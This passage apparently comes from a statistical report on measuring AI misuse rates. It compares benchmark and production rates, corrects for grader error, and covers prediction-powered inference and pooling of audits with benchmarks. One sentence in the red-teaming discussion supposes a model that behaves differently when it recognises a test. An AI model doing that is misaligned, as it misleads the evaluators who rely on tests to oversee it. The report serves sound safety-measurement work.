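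Benchmarks are on the favourable side of this limit because they use hard prompts. OpenAI's production rates for GPT-5.4 were mostly between 4 and 110 per 100,000, far too low for a few hundred random conversations to tell two models apart. On Challenging Prompts, most of GPT-5.4's unsafe rates were between 1% and 21%, high enough for a few hundred prompts to reveal a lot about behaviour on those prompts.

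Comparing models takes more data than certifying one. An 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, the chance would be only 23%. Related prompts also provide less information than independent ones. If a benchmark has m variants of each case and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, its effective size is its actual size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Sun and colleagues' 1,381 prompts average almost ten per original case, so with an assumed correlation of 0.1 they would be equivalent to about 740 independent ones.

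Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence. If a testing campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Matching that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with a p of 0.1%. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore wants developers to report both rates, not just how often attacks succeed. Developers can estimate the rate for unsafe models by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but the estimate would be misleading if that model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

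All of these claims concern the benchmark's prompts or the tester's attacks, and they don't automatically hold in deployment. Kaur describes a model that fails only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the benchmark but makes up nearly all of the model's traffic. The model could pass the benchmark and still fail on almost every real request. Only an assumption that links the benchmark's prompts to real requests rules this out.

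A benchmark with no failures can still be informative when combined with an audit. GPT-5.4 had no failures on roughly 300 prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so by the rule of three its compliance rate on such prompts is probably below 1%. If it complied with real attempts no more often than that, a production rate of 11.4 per 100,000 would require attempts in at least 1.1% of all turns. OpenAI could check this by counting attempts in its logs, which takes far fewer labels than counting misuse. If OpenAI found attempts in less than 1.1% of turns, it would know that the model complied with real attempts more often than the benchmark suggested.

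## Grader errors and differing definitions of misuse

A benchmark result is comparable with a count from a company's logs only if the same replies qualify as misuse in both, and often they don't. A system can behave identically in two sources and still have different measured misuse rates, because the people measuring it apply different policies, count different units or use graders that make different mistakes. An analyst who overlooks this will mistake the difference in rates for outcome shift and correct for a change in behaviour that didn't happen.

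### Policies and units

AI companies forbid different things, so Sheahan and Carroll did not use OpenAI's own categories when they compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had an OpenAI model flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned. Using a different OpenAI model as the judge reversed only 5 of the 105 pairwise rankings. But pooling requires the rates themselves, and a judge that flagged twice as many replies from every model would double the rates without changing the ranking.

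Definitions also change within a company. OpenAI changed its graders after it first published GPT-5's benchmark scores, so Williams and colleagues used recomputed scores to compare GPT-5 with later models. An outside auditor can also regrade a public benchmark, but can't recompute a production rate without the replies it was calculated from.

A stricter policy won't necessarily raise every rate by the same factor. Suppose it also forbids borderline replies, such as general accounts of how a common fraud works. If the benchmark has few borderline requests, the new policy might increase the benchmark's failures by 5% but double the number in traffic.

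Units are easier to convert, given the right data:

rate per conversation = rate per turn × turns per conversation / bad turns per bad conversation

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* reports an audit of public chatbot logs in which conversations averaged 1.93 user turns and flagged conversations averaged 1.40 flagged turns. The share of conversations flagged was therefore nearly 40% higher than the share of turns flagged. Converting between the two rates requires the average number of flagged turns per flagged conversation, which a benchmark of single prompts can't measure.

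### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real misuse that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. With the grader as the predictor, the earlier correction for label shift becomes

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for evaluations graded by language models.

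Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity labels both the traffic in the invented example, where the true misuse rate is 14.3 per 100,000, and a benchmark on which 30% of responses are unsafe.

| Source | True rate | Observed, specificity 99.99% | Observed, specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, per 100,000 | 14.3 | 23 | 113 |
| Benchmark | 30% | 27.0% | 27.1% |

With 99.99% specificity, the grader catches 12.9 of the 14.3 misuse cases and wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations. With 99.9% specificity, it wrongly flags 100, which makes the observed rate about eight times the true rate. On the benchmark, false alarms have little effect, but missed cases make the observed rate about a tenth too low.

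Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest, that false positives matter more than misses when violations are rare. They write their grader's prompts to minimise false positives while maintaining a minimum sensitivity. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

A grader's false alarms and misses cancel out at only one rate of misuse, which is about 100 per 100,000 for the grader with 99.99% specificity. That grader overstates lower rates and understates higher ones, so its errors can't shift the log-odds by the same amount in every source. The next table gives rates per 100,000 when the benchmark's true odds of misuse are ten times those of traffic in every stratum and the grader has 99.9% specificity.

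| Stratum | Traffic, true | Traffic, graded | Benchmark, true | Benchmark, graded | Graded odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 102 | 20 | 118 | 1.2 |
| Sensitive | 50 | 145 | 500 | 550 | 3.8 |
| Attack-like | 800 | 819 | 7,500 | 6,800 | 8.8 |

Grader error makes a constant tenfold shift in behaviour look like three different shifts. If an analyst fitted a single shift to these graded data, the estimate for all traffic would still equal the random audit's graded rate, 113 per 100,000. The analyst has to correct each source for grader error before pooling.

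Grader error can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a simulated deployment has a true rate of 5 per 100,000 and production has 15, a threefold error. If the same grader, with 99.99% specificity, labels both, the observed rates are 14.5 and 23.5, and the error appears to be only 1.6-fold. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so the values of τ calculated from their data describe errors in graded rates, and the errors in true rates could be larger.

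### How well the error rates must be known

The correction requires a very accurate estimate of specificity. If a grader raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless conversations, then by the rule of three its false positive rate is probably below 300 per 100,000, but that limit is 21 times the misuse rate in the example. If the true false positive rate is 10 per 100,000, people would have to label about 600,000 harmless conversations for the uncertainty about that rate to add no more than 10% to the relative standard error of the misuse rate. This is nearly as many as the 700,000 needed to measure misuse directly with the same precision.

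Researchers usually validate graders on far smaller sets. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a grader that matched similar review comments had a specificity of 96.8% (91 out of 94). The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. That may be acceptable for common events, but 3.2% is more than 200 times the misuse rate in the example. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

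Production data can put an upper limit on a grader's false positives without human labels. OpenAI's self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so its specificity on that traffic was at least about 99.996%. Even with that specificity, every reply it flagged could have been a false positive.

Low sensitivity makes the true rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and in one dataset it flagged nothing, so no correction could recover a rate from that result. The paper calculates that if such a check flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. It presents this range as a rough illustration, partly because the formula needs sensitivity per turn and the paper measured it per defect pattern.

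A grader's error rates may also differ between the models under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied cases where an analyst measures a grader on one model's answers and reuses the result for another. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. On biology questions, the same grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one correction for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

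Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before trusting a correction, but this check isn't enough when misuse is rare. At 90% sensitivity, graders with specificities of 99.99% and 99.9% both have a J of about 0.90, yet the first flags 23 cases per 100,000 and the second flags 113.

### An audit of public chatbot conversations

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* shows how much definitions and grader errors can change a published rate. It covers 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. It used two detectors. The first was a list of text patterns for insults, threats, jailbreaks and similar behaviour. The second was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects toxic content whether or not the user aims it at the AI.

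At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user turns, but the paper's final estimate of mistreatment aimed at the AI is 0.90%. The researchers first narrowed the definition by excluding turns flagged only for other reasons, such as sexual content, which reduced the rate to 3.00%. They then adjusted for precision, the share of flagged turns that are real cases.

| Flagged by | Turns | Precision | Estimated real cases |
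|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Harassment and hate classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | 30% | 13,500 |

Dividing 13,500 by the 1.5 million user turns gives 0.90%. This adjustment leaves out the cases that both detectors missed. A person checked 29 unflagged turns and found that 4 were missed cases of mistreatment in the broad sense. Twenty-nine turns are far too few to estimate a rate, but if they were typical, missed cases would make up about 13% of all turns, far more than the 0.90%.

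Mistreatment is a wider category than misuse because it includes insults even when the user requests nothing forbidden. The detectors also classify only what users wrote, not whether the model helped. The jailbreak category comes closest to attempted misuse, at 0.43% of turns before the precision adjustment and 0.35% after. According to the paper, none of these rates should be applied to ordinary deployments, because Arena users often come to test the models.

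Precision measured on one source is even less likely to hold on another than sensitivity or specificity, because it also depends on how common misuse is. In the invented example, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has a precision of 99.7% on the benchmark and 11% in traffic.

### Detectors trained on synthetic data

A developer may want to validate a detector on synthetic conversations so that nobody has to read users' messages. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They built detectors for eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, such as a model claiming to have emotions. Only one of the eight, encouraging users to violate someone's privacy, is close to misuse. They trained the detectors on 47,062 model replies to synthetic prompts, with 2.7% of the labels positive.

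The researchers calibrated their trained detectors by adjusting the scores to match the actual probability of a positive. They warn that calibration "should not be assumed to transfer unchanged to deployment traffic." A change in the base rate alone can make the scores inaccurate. Suppose a score means a 50% chance of a positive in data where 2.7% of cases are positive. In traffic where the rate is 14.3 per 100,000, the same score means a chance of about 0.5%, even if positives and negatives each look the same as before.

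Real conversations often look different from the synthetic ones used to test a detector. Akpinar and colleagues' simplest detector had an average precision of 76% on held-out synthetic replies but about 38% on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers had excluded role-play, which is very common in Replika conversations, from the training data. Their language-model judge flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body, mostly replies containing stage directions between asterisks. The researchers aren't sure whether the judge was right about those.

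The four detectors flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of the same 10,066 WildChat replies. The paper gives 0.4% for the judge and 1.5% for a combined system that flags a reply only if the judge also flags it. The combined rate should be the lower of the two, so the figures may have been swapped. None of these rates estimates prevalence, because the researchers checked flagged replies but not a random sample of unflagged ones.

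### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of carrying error rates over from elsewhere, a developer can measure the grader's errors on the traffic itself. Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones:

1. Run the grader on a large random sample of n conversations and record the share it flags, p̂.
2. Draw a smaller random sample of m conversations from the same traffic. Have both the grader and people label each one.
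3. Average the difference between the grader's label ŷ and the human label y over the smaller sample. This estimates the grader's net error.
4. Subtract that error from p̂:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

This is a form of data fusion. The larger sample supplies the distribution of machine labels, and the smaller one shows how machine and human labels are related. Random sampling ensures that this relation is the same in both samples, so the analyst doesn't have to make assumptions about a shift between them. Human labels from a benchmark would not be a suitable substitute, because the grader may make different errors there. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so any human mistakes remain in the estimate.

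*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for an average, the formula for prediction-powered inference (PPI) is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for a yes-or-no outcome. Let t be the grader's sensitivity, f its false positive rate (one minus specificity) and p the share it flags on average:

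Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)f + θ(1 − t) − (p − θ)²] / m

The first term shrinks as the machine labels more conversations. The second term contains (1 − θ)f + θ(1 − t), which is the share of conversations where the machine and human labels differ. An estimate from human labels alone would have variance θ(1 − θ)/m, so when misuse is rare, the method helps only if the labels differ less often than misuse occurs.

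A tuned version, introduced in *PPI++* (2023), gives the machine labels a weight λ:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂ₘ)

Here ȳ is the misuse rate according to the human labels, and p̂ₘ is the share of the human-labelled sample that the grader flags. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader's labels. Chen and colleagues prove that the best λ reaches the efficiency bound when the outcome is yes or no. If misuse is rare and the grader's labels are unlimited, the best λ removes a share of the variance roughly equal to the grader's sensitivity times its precision.

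The table applies these formulas to the invented example, with 100,000 human labels, unlimited machine labels and 90% sensitivity. Each entry is a relative standard error.

| Grader's specificity | Human labels alone | Sensitivity and specificity correction | Prediction-powered | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 26% | 78% | 70% | 25% |
| 99.99% | 26% | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| 99.999% | 26% | 12% | 11% | 11% |

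When the grader has 99.9% specificity, the two untuned methods do far worse than ignoring the grader. In large samples, the tuned version never does worse than ignoring it, but it does much better only if the grader's specificity is extremely high.

#### Results for evaluating language models

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using people's labels for 10% of the comparisons and a language model's for the rest. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave 90% intervals that were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, for a win rate that must lie between 0 and 1. The tuned version's intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

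Each test had only 41 to 49 human labels, which on their own would give intervals no wider than about 0.26 by the usual formula. The machine labels apparently added nothing. The graders were weak, as their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing.

Most work of this kind assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An auditor who uses earlier results to choose which conversations to label next needs one of the newer extensions.

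#### When the human sample has few positives

The formulas describe average performance over many samples, but one small sample can be badly misleading. Suppose people label 1,000 conversations in the example and the grader has 99.99% specificity. There is an 89% chance that the people and the grader agree on all of them. The original method then subtracts nothing and reports the grader's raw rate of 23 per 100,000, with a standard error that includes no uncertainty about the grader. If the sample happens to contain one false alarm, the estimate falls by 100, to about −77 per 100,000.

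The tuned version instead fails when the sample contains no misuse, which has an 87% chance of happening, because the estimated λ and misuse rate are then both zero. *No Free Lunch* (2025) studied samples of fewer than 50 human labels and found that a common way of choosing λ, which uses the same labels twice, gave intervals that were too narrow. With some graders, the estimates were also less accurate than human labels alone until the sample passed a certain size.

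The developer can get a more precise estimate by selecting conversations for human review with known probabilities. Suppose the grader labels 10 million conversations, and people review all of the roughly 2,300 it flags plus 100,000 random unflagged ones. The relative standard error falls to about 9%, compared with 19% for the tuned method with a simple random sample of about the same size. Nearly all the remaining error comes from misuse that the grader missed. The 100,000 unflagged conversations would contain only 1.4 such cases on average, and there is a 24% chance that they would contain none. In that case, the estimate would be about 10% too low, and its reported standard error would be only about 3%.

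## Testing and bounding a shift that is not known

Even after correcting both sources for grader error, an analyst may not have a trustworthy formula for the shift. In OpenAI's figures, the ratio between benchmark and production rates varied almost ninefold from model to model in the worst category. But an audit contains real outcomes, so the analyst could use it to check the benchmark before pooling the two sources.

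### How many positives a check needs

Suppose a corrected benchmark gives a forecast of the misuse rate, and the benchmark is so large that the forecast has no sampling error. If the audit finds m positives, the logarithm of the audit's rate divided by the forecast has a standard error of 1/√m. A test at the 5% level reports a difference when this logarithm is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in all. Detecting a twofold difference therefore requires

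log 2 = 2.80 / √m, so m = (2.80 / 0.693)² ≈ 16

In the invented example, finding 16 positives requires auditing about 114,000 conversations. An audit of that size already gives an estimate with a relative standard error of 25% without any benchmark.

| Difference to detect | Positives needed | Relative standard error of the audit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 | 39% |
| 2-fold | 16 | 25% |
| 1.5-fold | 48 | 14% |
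| 1.25-fold | 158 | 8% |
| 1.1-fold | 864 | 3% |

In each row, the audit's standard error is about a third of the difference it can detect, on the log scale. A good benchmark therefore adds much less to an audit that is large enough to expose a bad one. The formula also slightly overstates the test's power when the real rate is above the forecast. With exact Poisson counts and 16 expected positives, the power is 87% if the real rate is half the forecast but only 63% if it is double.

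Checking that the shift is the same in every stratum takes more data. If a share s of the positives falls in one stratum, the estimated difference between its log shift and that of the rest has variance

1/(ms) + 1/(m(1 − s)) = 1/(m s(1 − s))

Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, detecting a twofold difference takes at least 65 positives. Comparing attack-like conversations with the rest takes 66, close to this minimum. Ordinary conversations supply only 13% of the positives, so comparing them with the rest takes about 148 positives, which requires auditing just over a million conversations. At that size, the audit alone has a relative standard error of 8%.

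An analyst can also require the audit to show that the difference is small before pooling. *On the two-step hybrid design for augmenting randomized trials using real-world data* (2025) describes this approach for clinical trials, where the analyst sets a margin in advance and runs two one-sided tests. For 80% power, it takes about 18 positives to show that a perfectly accurate benchmark is within a factor of two of traffic, and about 170 to show that it is within a factor of 1.25. This guards against treating a weak test's failure to detect a difference as evidence of agreement, but it doesn't reduce the data needed.

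### When a biased benchmark still helps

A benchmark can be biased and still beat a very noisy audit. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, study a small randomized trial and a much larger observational dataset. Pooling the two reduces the mean squared error only if the bias of the large dataset is smaller than the standard error of the trial's estimate. For a misuse rate, a very large benchmark with bias b on the log scale beats an audit with m positives only if

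|b| < 1/√m

To beat an audit with 16 positives, the benchmark has to be within a factor of 1.28 of the truth. More generally, a benchmark with log error b beats an audit only if the audit's expected number of positives, m, is less than 1/b². OpenAI's benchmark forecasts had a typical log error of 0.84, so they would usually beat only an audit with fewer than 1.4 expected positives. For simulated deployments, the limit is 2.6.

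The test has little power at the break-even point, where this rule matters. If the bias is at that point, the true difference is one standard error, and a test at the 5% level has a 17% chance of detecting it. A larger audit doesn't raise that chance, because the break-even point shrinks along with the standard error.

### Testing and then pooling

Clinical statisticians call the obvious procedure test-then-pool. The analyst compares the outside data with the trial's own control group, pools them if the test finds no significant difference, and otherwise uses the trial alone. *Leveraging external data in the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (2024) points out that the final analysis ignores this selection. The confidence intervals from that analysis are therefore wrong, by an amount that can be calculated.

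In *Introducing the b-value*, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) derive the distribution of the test-then-pool estimate when one source is unbiased, the other has an unknown bias, and both have normally distributed errors. The table applies their set-up to an audit with 16 positives and a benchmark with as much information as 160 positives. The analyst tests at the 5% level and then computes an ordinary 95% interval.

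| Benchmark overstates the rate by a factor of | Chance of pooling | Chance that the interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 95% | 92% |
| 1.13 | 92% | 67% |
| 1.28 | 84% | 25% |
| 1.65 | 52% | 45% |
| 2.1 | 18% | 79% |
| 2.7 | 3% | 94% |

Large biases do little harm because the test detects them. But a bias of 28% usually goes undetected, and the pooled interval is so narrow that it nearly always excludes the true rate.

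Adding more outside data can increase false positives. *Leveraging External Data for Testing Experimental Therapies with Biomarker Interactions* (2025) simulated trials that added patients from hospital records. A test that simply pooled the data was meant to find a nonexistent effect 5% of the time, but did so 10% of the time with 50 outside patients and up to 36% of the time with 250. *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022) calls test-then-pool a "high-risk, high-reward strategy", since a test that rarely rejects outside data lets in good data as well as bad.

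The choice of benchmarks can introduce bias before any test is run. Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, give the example of three old trials with response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Researchers who expect 20% might find a plausible reason to drop the third trial, which lowers the pooled rate to 17.5%. In simulations with small new trials, the more flexible kinds of selection biased the estimated treatment effect by 2 to 3 percentage points when test-then-pool was used. A developer with several benchmarks could introduce the same kind of bias by leaving out the one with the most failures, so it should choose its benchmarks before looking at the results.

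#### Limiting how far the benchmark can move the estimate

Soft thresholding combines the two sources as usual when they roughly agree. When they disagree, it moves the audit's estimate towards the benchmark by a fixed maximum amount instead of dropping the benchmark. Lin, Bickel and Ding prefer it to the all-or-nothing decision because its worst-case error is lower. In an example in *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023), the best threshold was 0.64 standard errors, far below the usual 1.96. With that threshold and 14 positives, even a benchmark of unlimited size could change the audit's estimate by at most about 19%.

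Soft thresholding improves the estimate but doesn't justify a much narrower confidence interval. Chen and colleagues, who also derived the break-even rule, prove that an estimator can adapt to an unknown bias almost as well as if its size were known, but confidence intervals generally can't. An interval that must be valid for large biases stays about as wide as the one from the unbiased data, even when the bias is zero.

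Statisticians still disagree about whether outside data can add power to a test when the false-positive rate is strictly controlled. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argued in 2020 that it can't, according to *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of methods for using data on patients from outside a trial. The review responds that their proof applies only where a single test is the most powerful one available, a condition many realistic trials don't meet. Comparing the number of positives in a random audit with a legal limit does meet it, so a regulator who insists on a fixed error rate whatever the benchmark's bias gains no power from the benchmark.

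The alternative is to state a maximum bias. Lin, Bickel and Ding report an interval for each assumed maximum, along with the b-value, which is the maximum at which the conclusion changes. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether misuse is below 20 per 100,000. An audit of 100,000 finds 14 positives, but its interval reaches 23.5, so the audit alone can't show that misuse is below 20. A corrected benchmark that carries as much information as 160 audit positives also predicts 14 per 100,000. If the benchmark has no bias, the pooled interval runs from about 12 to 16. The interval widens as more bias is allowed, and it reaches 20 when the benchmark could be off by a factor of 1.29, which is the b-value. OpenAI's simulated deployments were typically off by a factor of 1.9 and its benchmark forecasts by 2.3, so neither would be accurate enough to show that misuse is below 20.

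### Learning the likely error from past launches

A developer can base its assumptions about bias on earlier deployments. It can apply those assumptions with, for example, a power prior, which discounts the benchmark by raising its likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. With a Poisson count, a benchmark worth k positives counts as a₀k positives. By the earlier rule for outside knowledge, a benchmark whose typical log error is 0.84 should count as only 1.4 positives. If the benchmark is worth 160 positives before discounting, a₀ should be about 0.009.

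The developer can't learn a₀ from the current audit. *Externally Controlled Trials* reports that the data contain very little information about a₀, and that using the data to choose it works poorly even when the two sources agree.

A hierarchical model instead treats the shift at each launch as a draw from a common distribution and estimates its spread, τ. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of launches. If the errors at three launches are normal with mean zero and give a τ of 0.62, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.35 to 2.3, so the forecast could carry as much information as 8 positives or as little as 0.2. With ten launches and the same estimate of τ, the range is still 5.3 to 0.8. Larger benchmarks don't narrow this range, and splitting one benchmark into parts doesn't replace having more launches, because parts of the same dataset usually differ less than separate datasets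 do.

The separate categories in OpenAI's record add some information, but the same pipeline produced all the forecasts at each launch, so the 27 errors are not independent. Other developers could build a similar record by saving each forecast and publishing it with the rate they later measured.

Partial pooling tolerates much more bias than full pooling. If the developer weights a very large benchmark according to τ, the result beats the audit alone whenever

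b² < 1/m + 2τ²

With 16 positives and a τ of 0.62, the benchmark can be wrong by a factor of 2.5 before using it makes the estimate worse, compared with 1.28 under full pooling. But if the developer has the right τ, using the benchmark reduces the expected squared error by only 14%.

A robust prior offers further protection by mixing the benchmark-based prior with a vague one, which dominates if the audit strongly disagrees with the benchmarks. Chiam and colleagues tested a version that gave the vague prior 10% of the weight. When the trials' true rates varied little or moderately, and the old trials were small, it kept false positives close to the intended 2.5%. When the rates varied a lot, false positives exceeded that level. These three levels of variation imply typical differences between two trials of 0.14, 0.42 and 0.71 on the log-odds scale. The corresponding figure for OpenAI's simulations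 is 0.62, which is closer to the highest level than the middle one, and the figure for its benchmark forecasts is 0.84, which is above all three.

### Differences that the text doesn't show

A developer with no record of past launches could try to use the data to bound the bias. It might start by reweighting the benchmark on everything a language model can extract from the prompts. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) explains why this can leave part of the shift uncorrected. Some relevant facts aren't in the text, such as whether a question about lethal doses comes from a nurse or a poisoner. Other facts are in the text but are lost when software converts the text into a list of numbers, called a representation.

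They bound the resulting bias by a product of five terms:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The analyst can calculate two of these from the data:

- σ² is the average squared error when the representation predicts the outcome in the source. It is lower when the prediction is better.
- ν² is the average squared density ratio in the source. It equals 1 if the source and target look identical, and it rises as overlap gets worse.

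The other three describe the omitted variables, so the analyst has to assume values for them:

- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportional increase in ν² if the density ratio also took those variables into account.
- ρ measures how strongly the errors in the predicted outcome and in the density ratio go together. If they are unrelated, there is no bias.

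#### Tests on altered mathematics problems

The researchers tested the approach on MATH, a set of competition problems, and two altered versions of it. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed to solve the problems. They used GPT-4.1, which they expected had seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones. The standard doubly robust correction overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both altered versions, especially the one with new logic. The worst-case bound reached the true performance as the researchers assumed stronger omitted variables.

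Several weaker representations gave a ν² close to 1 for the problems with new logic, which suggests almost perfect overlap. GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much higher value. The weaker representations did not capture the change in logic. A low ν² can therefore mean either that two datasets are similar or that the representation does not capture how they differ.

#### The bound for a hand-picked benchmark

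For the three-stratum benchmark, with traffic share q and benchmark share b, the overlap term is

ν² = Σ q²/b = 0.81/0.05 + 0.0081/0.15 + 0.0001/0.80 ≈ 16.3

Almost all of it comes from ordinary conversations, which the benchmark barely covers. The benchmark also contains far more misuse than traffic, so σ is larger too. If the benchmark's rates within each stratum match those in traffic, σ is 0.080 and the bound is 32,300 per 100,000 multiplied by ρ × C_Y × C_D. For a source with the same mix as traffic, the bound would be 1,200 per 100,000 multiplied by the same product, about 27 times smaller.

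Suppose ρ is 1 and both C terms are 0.1, so that the omitted variables would explain 1% of the remaining variation and raise ν² by 1%. The bias could then be as large as 323 per 100,000, while the misuse rate is 14.3 per 100,000. The bound is so loose because it combines the attack-like stratum's variable outcomes with the ordinary stratum's large weights. Applying it to each stratum separately and adding up the results, weighted by traffic, gives a bound of 6.9 per 100,000, which is still about half the misuse rate but tight enough to use.

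When misuse is rare, it is easy to set the assumed strengths too high. Suppose half the ordinary prompts had a misuse rate of 1 per 100,000 and the other half had a rate of 3 per 100,000. Knowing which half a prompt belonged to would explain only 0.0005% of the variation in outcomes, even though the risk is three times as high in one half as in the other. Setting C_Y² to 1% would therefore assume a far stronger effect than this, although 1% may seem small.

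Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the strengths by deleting known features and measuring how much the deletion matters. This requires labels for individual benchmark prompts and the text of real conversations. Outsiders can get labels by running a public benchmark, but they would have to use a public collection such as WildChat in place of the traffic. With labelled traffic, an analyst could instead infer the strengths from the observed error, although an audit with 14 positives would give only a rough estimate.

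Other bounds cover every possible shift up to a given size. Gupta and Rothenhäusler, in *The s-value*, measure size by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A divergence as small as 0.01, which corresponds to moving a bell curve by a seventh of its standard deviation, could raise a misuse rate of 14.3 per 100,000 to about 415. Their method can also restrict the shift to one variable. If only the mix of strata can change, the same divergence raises the rate to at most about 28. For a rare outcome, a worst-case bound is useful only if the analyst can rule out most kinds of shift in advance.

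### Treating the shift as random

In *Data quality or data quantity?*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025) assume that a shift is the sum of many small, independent changes that make some kinds of cases slightly more common and others slightly less. Under this model, visible features and outcomes shift by similar amounts relative to their natural variation, so an analyst can estimate how much outcomes have shifted without outcome data, by comparing the averages of many features.

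If the shift has variance δ², then n₁ observations from the target and n₂ from another source are together worth

n₁ + 1/(δ² + 1/n₂)

target observations. The paper's data usefulness coefficient is the proportion by which a new dataset should reduce prediction error. When there is no shift, it is simply n₂/(n₁ + n₂).

The method did well in a test with US census data, which involved predicting incomes in California from data on 30 Californians and 1,000 people from another state. The coefficient ranked New York and New Jersey above Pennsylvania and Ohio as sources of data, and they did give better predictions. *Beyond Reweighting* found support for the random-shift model in data from 650 studies.

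For a misuse rate, the formula agrees with the rule that a forecast is as informative as 1/τ² positives, but it estimates τ from the features. At 14.3 cases per 100,000, a source as informative as 2.6 positives is as informative as about 18,000 conversations. To reach that level, its feature averages would typically have to be within 0.7% of a standard deviation of those in traffic. The invented benchmark's averages are much further away. With the three strata as features, the average squared difference is about 24, so all 2,000 prompts together would be only as informative as 0.04 of a conversation.

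That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because benchmark authors choose prompts deliberately, which breaks the model's main assumption. The model is more plausible for two months of the same deployment, or for the traffic of successive AI models. It needs more features than sources, but only the average of each feature, so a developer could publish average conversation length or the share of traffic in each language without revealing any conversations. Misuse rates by category, which OpenAI has published, are not enough.

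### Splitting a change into its causes

An analyst with labelled data from both populations can measure each kind of shift directly. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by constructing a shared mix of cases that gives most weight to those common in both populations. A type of case with share b in one population and share q in the other gets a weight proportional to bq/(b + q). The method moves from one population to the shared mix, switches outcome rates while holding the mix fixed, and then moves to the other population.

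The next table does this for the invented benchmark whose attack-like prompts succeed ten times as often as real attacks.

| Mix of conversations | Outcome rates from | Misuse per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 6,408 |
| Shared | Benchmark | 722 |
| Shared | Traffic | 95 |
| Traffic | Traffic | 14.3 |

The two changes of mix account for 90% of the total difference and the outcome shift for only 10%, but reweighting to correct the mix alone still gives 86.3 per 100,000, six times the true rate. This is because the decomposition measures differences in cases per 100,000, and the benchmark's starting rate is so high that even a small part of the gap can be several times the rate in traffic.

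The method is better for finding the source of a problem than for making an estimate more precise. It needs individual conversations from both populations, with the same recorded features and kind of labels, so in practice only the developer can run it on real traffic. If most of the gap comes from rare kinds of conversation, the developer should add those to the benchmark. If the outcome rates differ, the developer should check whether the benchmark tests the same system that users get, then look for a recorded feature that explains the remaining difference.
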